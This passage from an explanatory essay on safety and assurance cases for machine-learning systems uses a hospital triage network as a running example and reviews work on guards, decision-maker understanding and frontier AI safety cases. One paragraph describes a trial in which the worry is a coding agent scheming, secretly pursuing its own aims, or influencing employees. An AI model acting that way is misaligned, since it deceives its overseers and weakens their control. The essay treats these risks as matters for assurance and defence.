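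If changing the code instead moves some scores by 40 points, the hospital has found a defeater, a specific reason to expect wrong scores for mild cases from Hospital B. It could remove the code and retrain the network, but its 3,000 clean tests would then apply to the old version. It could test the new version on the stored records, as long as nobody had used them to train or choose that version.

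Excluding Hospital B's patients would be quicker. It would leave 2,820 clean tests and a bound of about 0.106%, so the hospital would have to test another 180 patients to reach its target. The hospital could also keep using the network for everyone and ask Hospital B to report any change in its referrals, but the system's safety would then depend on Hospital B's staff remembering to report it.

### Relying less on the network

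Some safety engineers would rather reduce reliance on the network than try to explain it better. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the classical requirement that engineers understand the behaviour of critical components almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend surrounding the AI with "guards", simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means and that limit the harm when the AI is wrong. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the opposite of what is needed.

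Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of explanations because people can manipulate them and lay readers cannot verify them. But they see a use for explanations that can be checked independently. For example, simple software could check an oxygen level cited in an explanation against the monitor's reading.

In the hospital, a guard could be a rule that nobody with oxygen below 88% goes to an ordinary ward without a doctor's approval, whatever the network's score. If the network underrates 1 in 100 of these patients, staff forget the rule for 1 in 100, and the failures are independent, both safeguards fail for only 1 in 10,000. But a faulty monitor that reads 95% for a patient whose real level is 84% would make both fail. With a guard in place, the hospital's case depends less on explaining the network and more on showing that the same fault won't disable both.

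Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards have limits. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning too. For such guards, they list explanations as one way to reduce how much people have to trust the AI. The hospital's rule also does nothing about inflated scores for patients with normal oxygen. Those patients would need another guard, such as a doctor who confirms each intensive-care admission without seeing the score.

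### Assessing the person who decides

Somebody has to read the assurance case and approve the system, however good the case is. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be adequate evidence that its writers understood the system. They think time pressure and AI-written documents are weakening that evidence, so they want the decision-maker's own understanding to be assessable.

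She has to understand four things: the safety justification, the system in its context, the decision with its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. For each, she has to demonstrate five capabilities. Some of the tests for the hospital's director might look like this.

| Capability | Invented test for the director |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how 3,000 clean tests lead to a bound of 0.1% |
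| Explain | Describe the case in her own words to a doctor who opposes it |
| Predict | Work out what happens to the bound if Hospital B sends milder patients |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible argument for approval |
| Revise | State what the hospital could still claim without its data on Hospital B |

The director can defer to a statistician about the formula if she records why his judgement deserves her confidence. She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item.

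Barrett and colleagues also want people to identify the simplifications in a case and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. They take this idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such simplifications felicitous falsehoods. The 3/n formula, for example, treats patients as random draws from a pool that never changes. No hospital has such a pool, but the simplification is true enough while referral habits are stable. A director who knows only the final figure of 0.1% won't know to stop relying on it if those habits change.

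The researchers tried their method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to write its software with a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, and the main worry is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. The team first tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. That case covered use inside Google and, as the team read it, harms above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

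The team could not make a case for the original plan, so it added more controls and replaced the decision to deploy the agent with one about investing in further controls and evidence. It also compared the case with official guidance on human insider threats and found it had missed the risk that the agent might influence employees.

The trial is decent evidence that the method leads people to ask useful questions. It doesn't show that they understand a system better or make better decisions afterwards. The researchers devised tests for all four objects and all five capabilities, but nobody has taken them yet. They also tried out their own method on an invented company, with no real evidence about its controls and no comparison team using an ordinary safety case. The tests still seem worth trying, because how well people feel they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether they can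 predict a model's behaviour.

### Criticism of frontier AI safety cases

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers have published several outlines of safety cases for the most advanced models. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised this work for using the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the method. They mainly object that these cases justify a finished model at release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not just because it didn't crash in tests.

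Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. One influential paper covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask when a badly specified goal, already a recognised hazard, would become serious enough to count. In another published outline, they find evidence attached directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

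The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate how a change to a wing will affect the loads on it, while AI developers know much less about how a change in training will affect a model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI. Their example assurance case, which covers two hazards, is an illustration built from existing research, so it doesn't show that their approach works for a real model.

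Even so, they are right that a case should begin before release. If it began only once the intensive-care network was finished, it would be too late to keep the hospital code out of training, and if it ended at release, it would include no plan for noticing a change in referrals.

### Whether a good case can mislead

A well-written case might make people more confident than the evidence warrants. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Barrett and colleagues describe a related problem, "pathological coherence", in which a case is perfectly consistent because its writers left out awkward facts or narrowed the boundary of the system until the remaining claims were easy to defend. A tidy attribution chart could make such a case look even better. Feakins and colleagues cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt,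 who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

The worry is reasonable. If skilled writers can produce a convincing case for 95 of 100 fit systems and 80 of 100 unfit ones, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so a convincing case is hardly better evidence than a plausible explanation. But evidence presented without an argument can mislead too. The 3,000 clean tests looked impressive on their own, and the hospital noticed what they didn't cover only when it tried to derive its claim from them.

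A case deserves more confidence if capable people have tried hard to break it, and the hospital can measure how thorough they were. It could plant 10 flaws in a copy of the case, such as a mismatched version number or a missing group of patients, and give the copy to reviewers who don't know which flaws are planted. If they find 7 of the 10, along with 14 real flaws, they are probably finding about 70% of the flaws. That suggests there are 20 real flaws in total, with 6 still undiscovered, or more if the real flaws are harder to spot than the planted ones.
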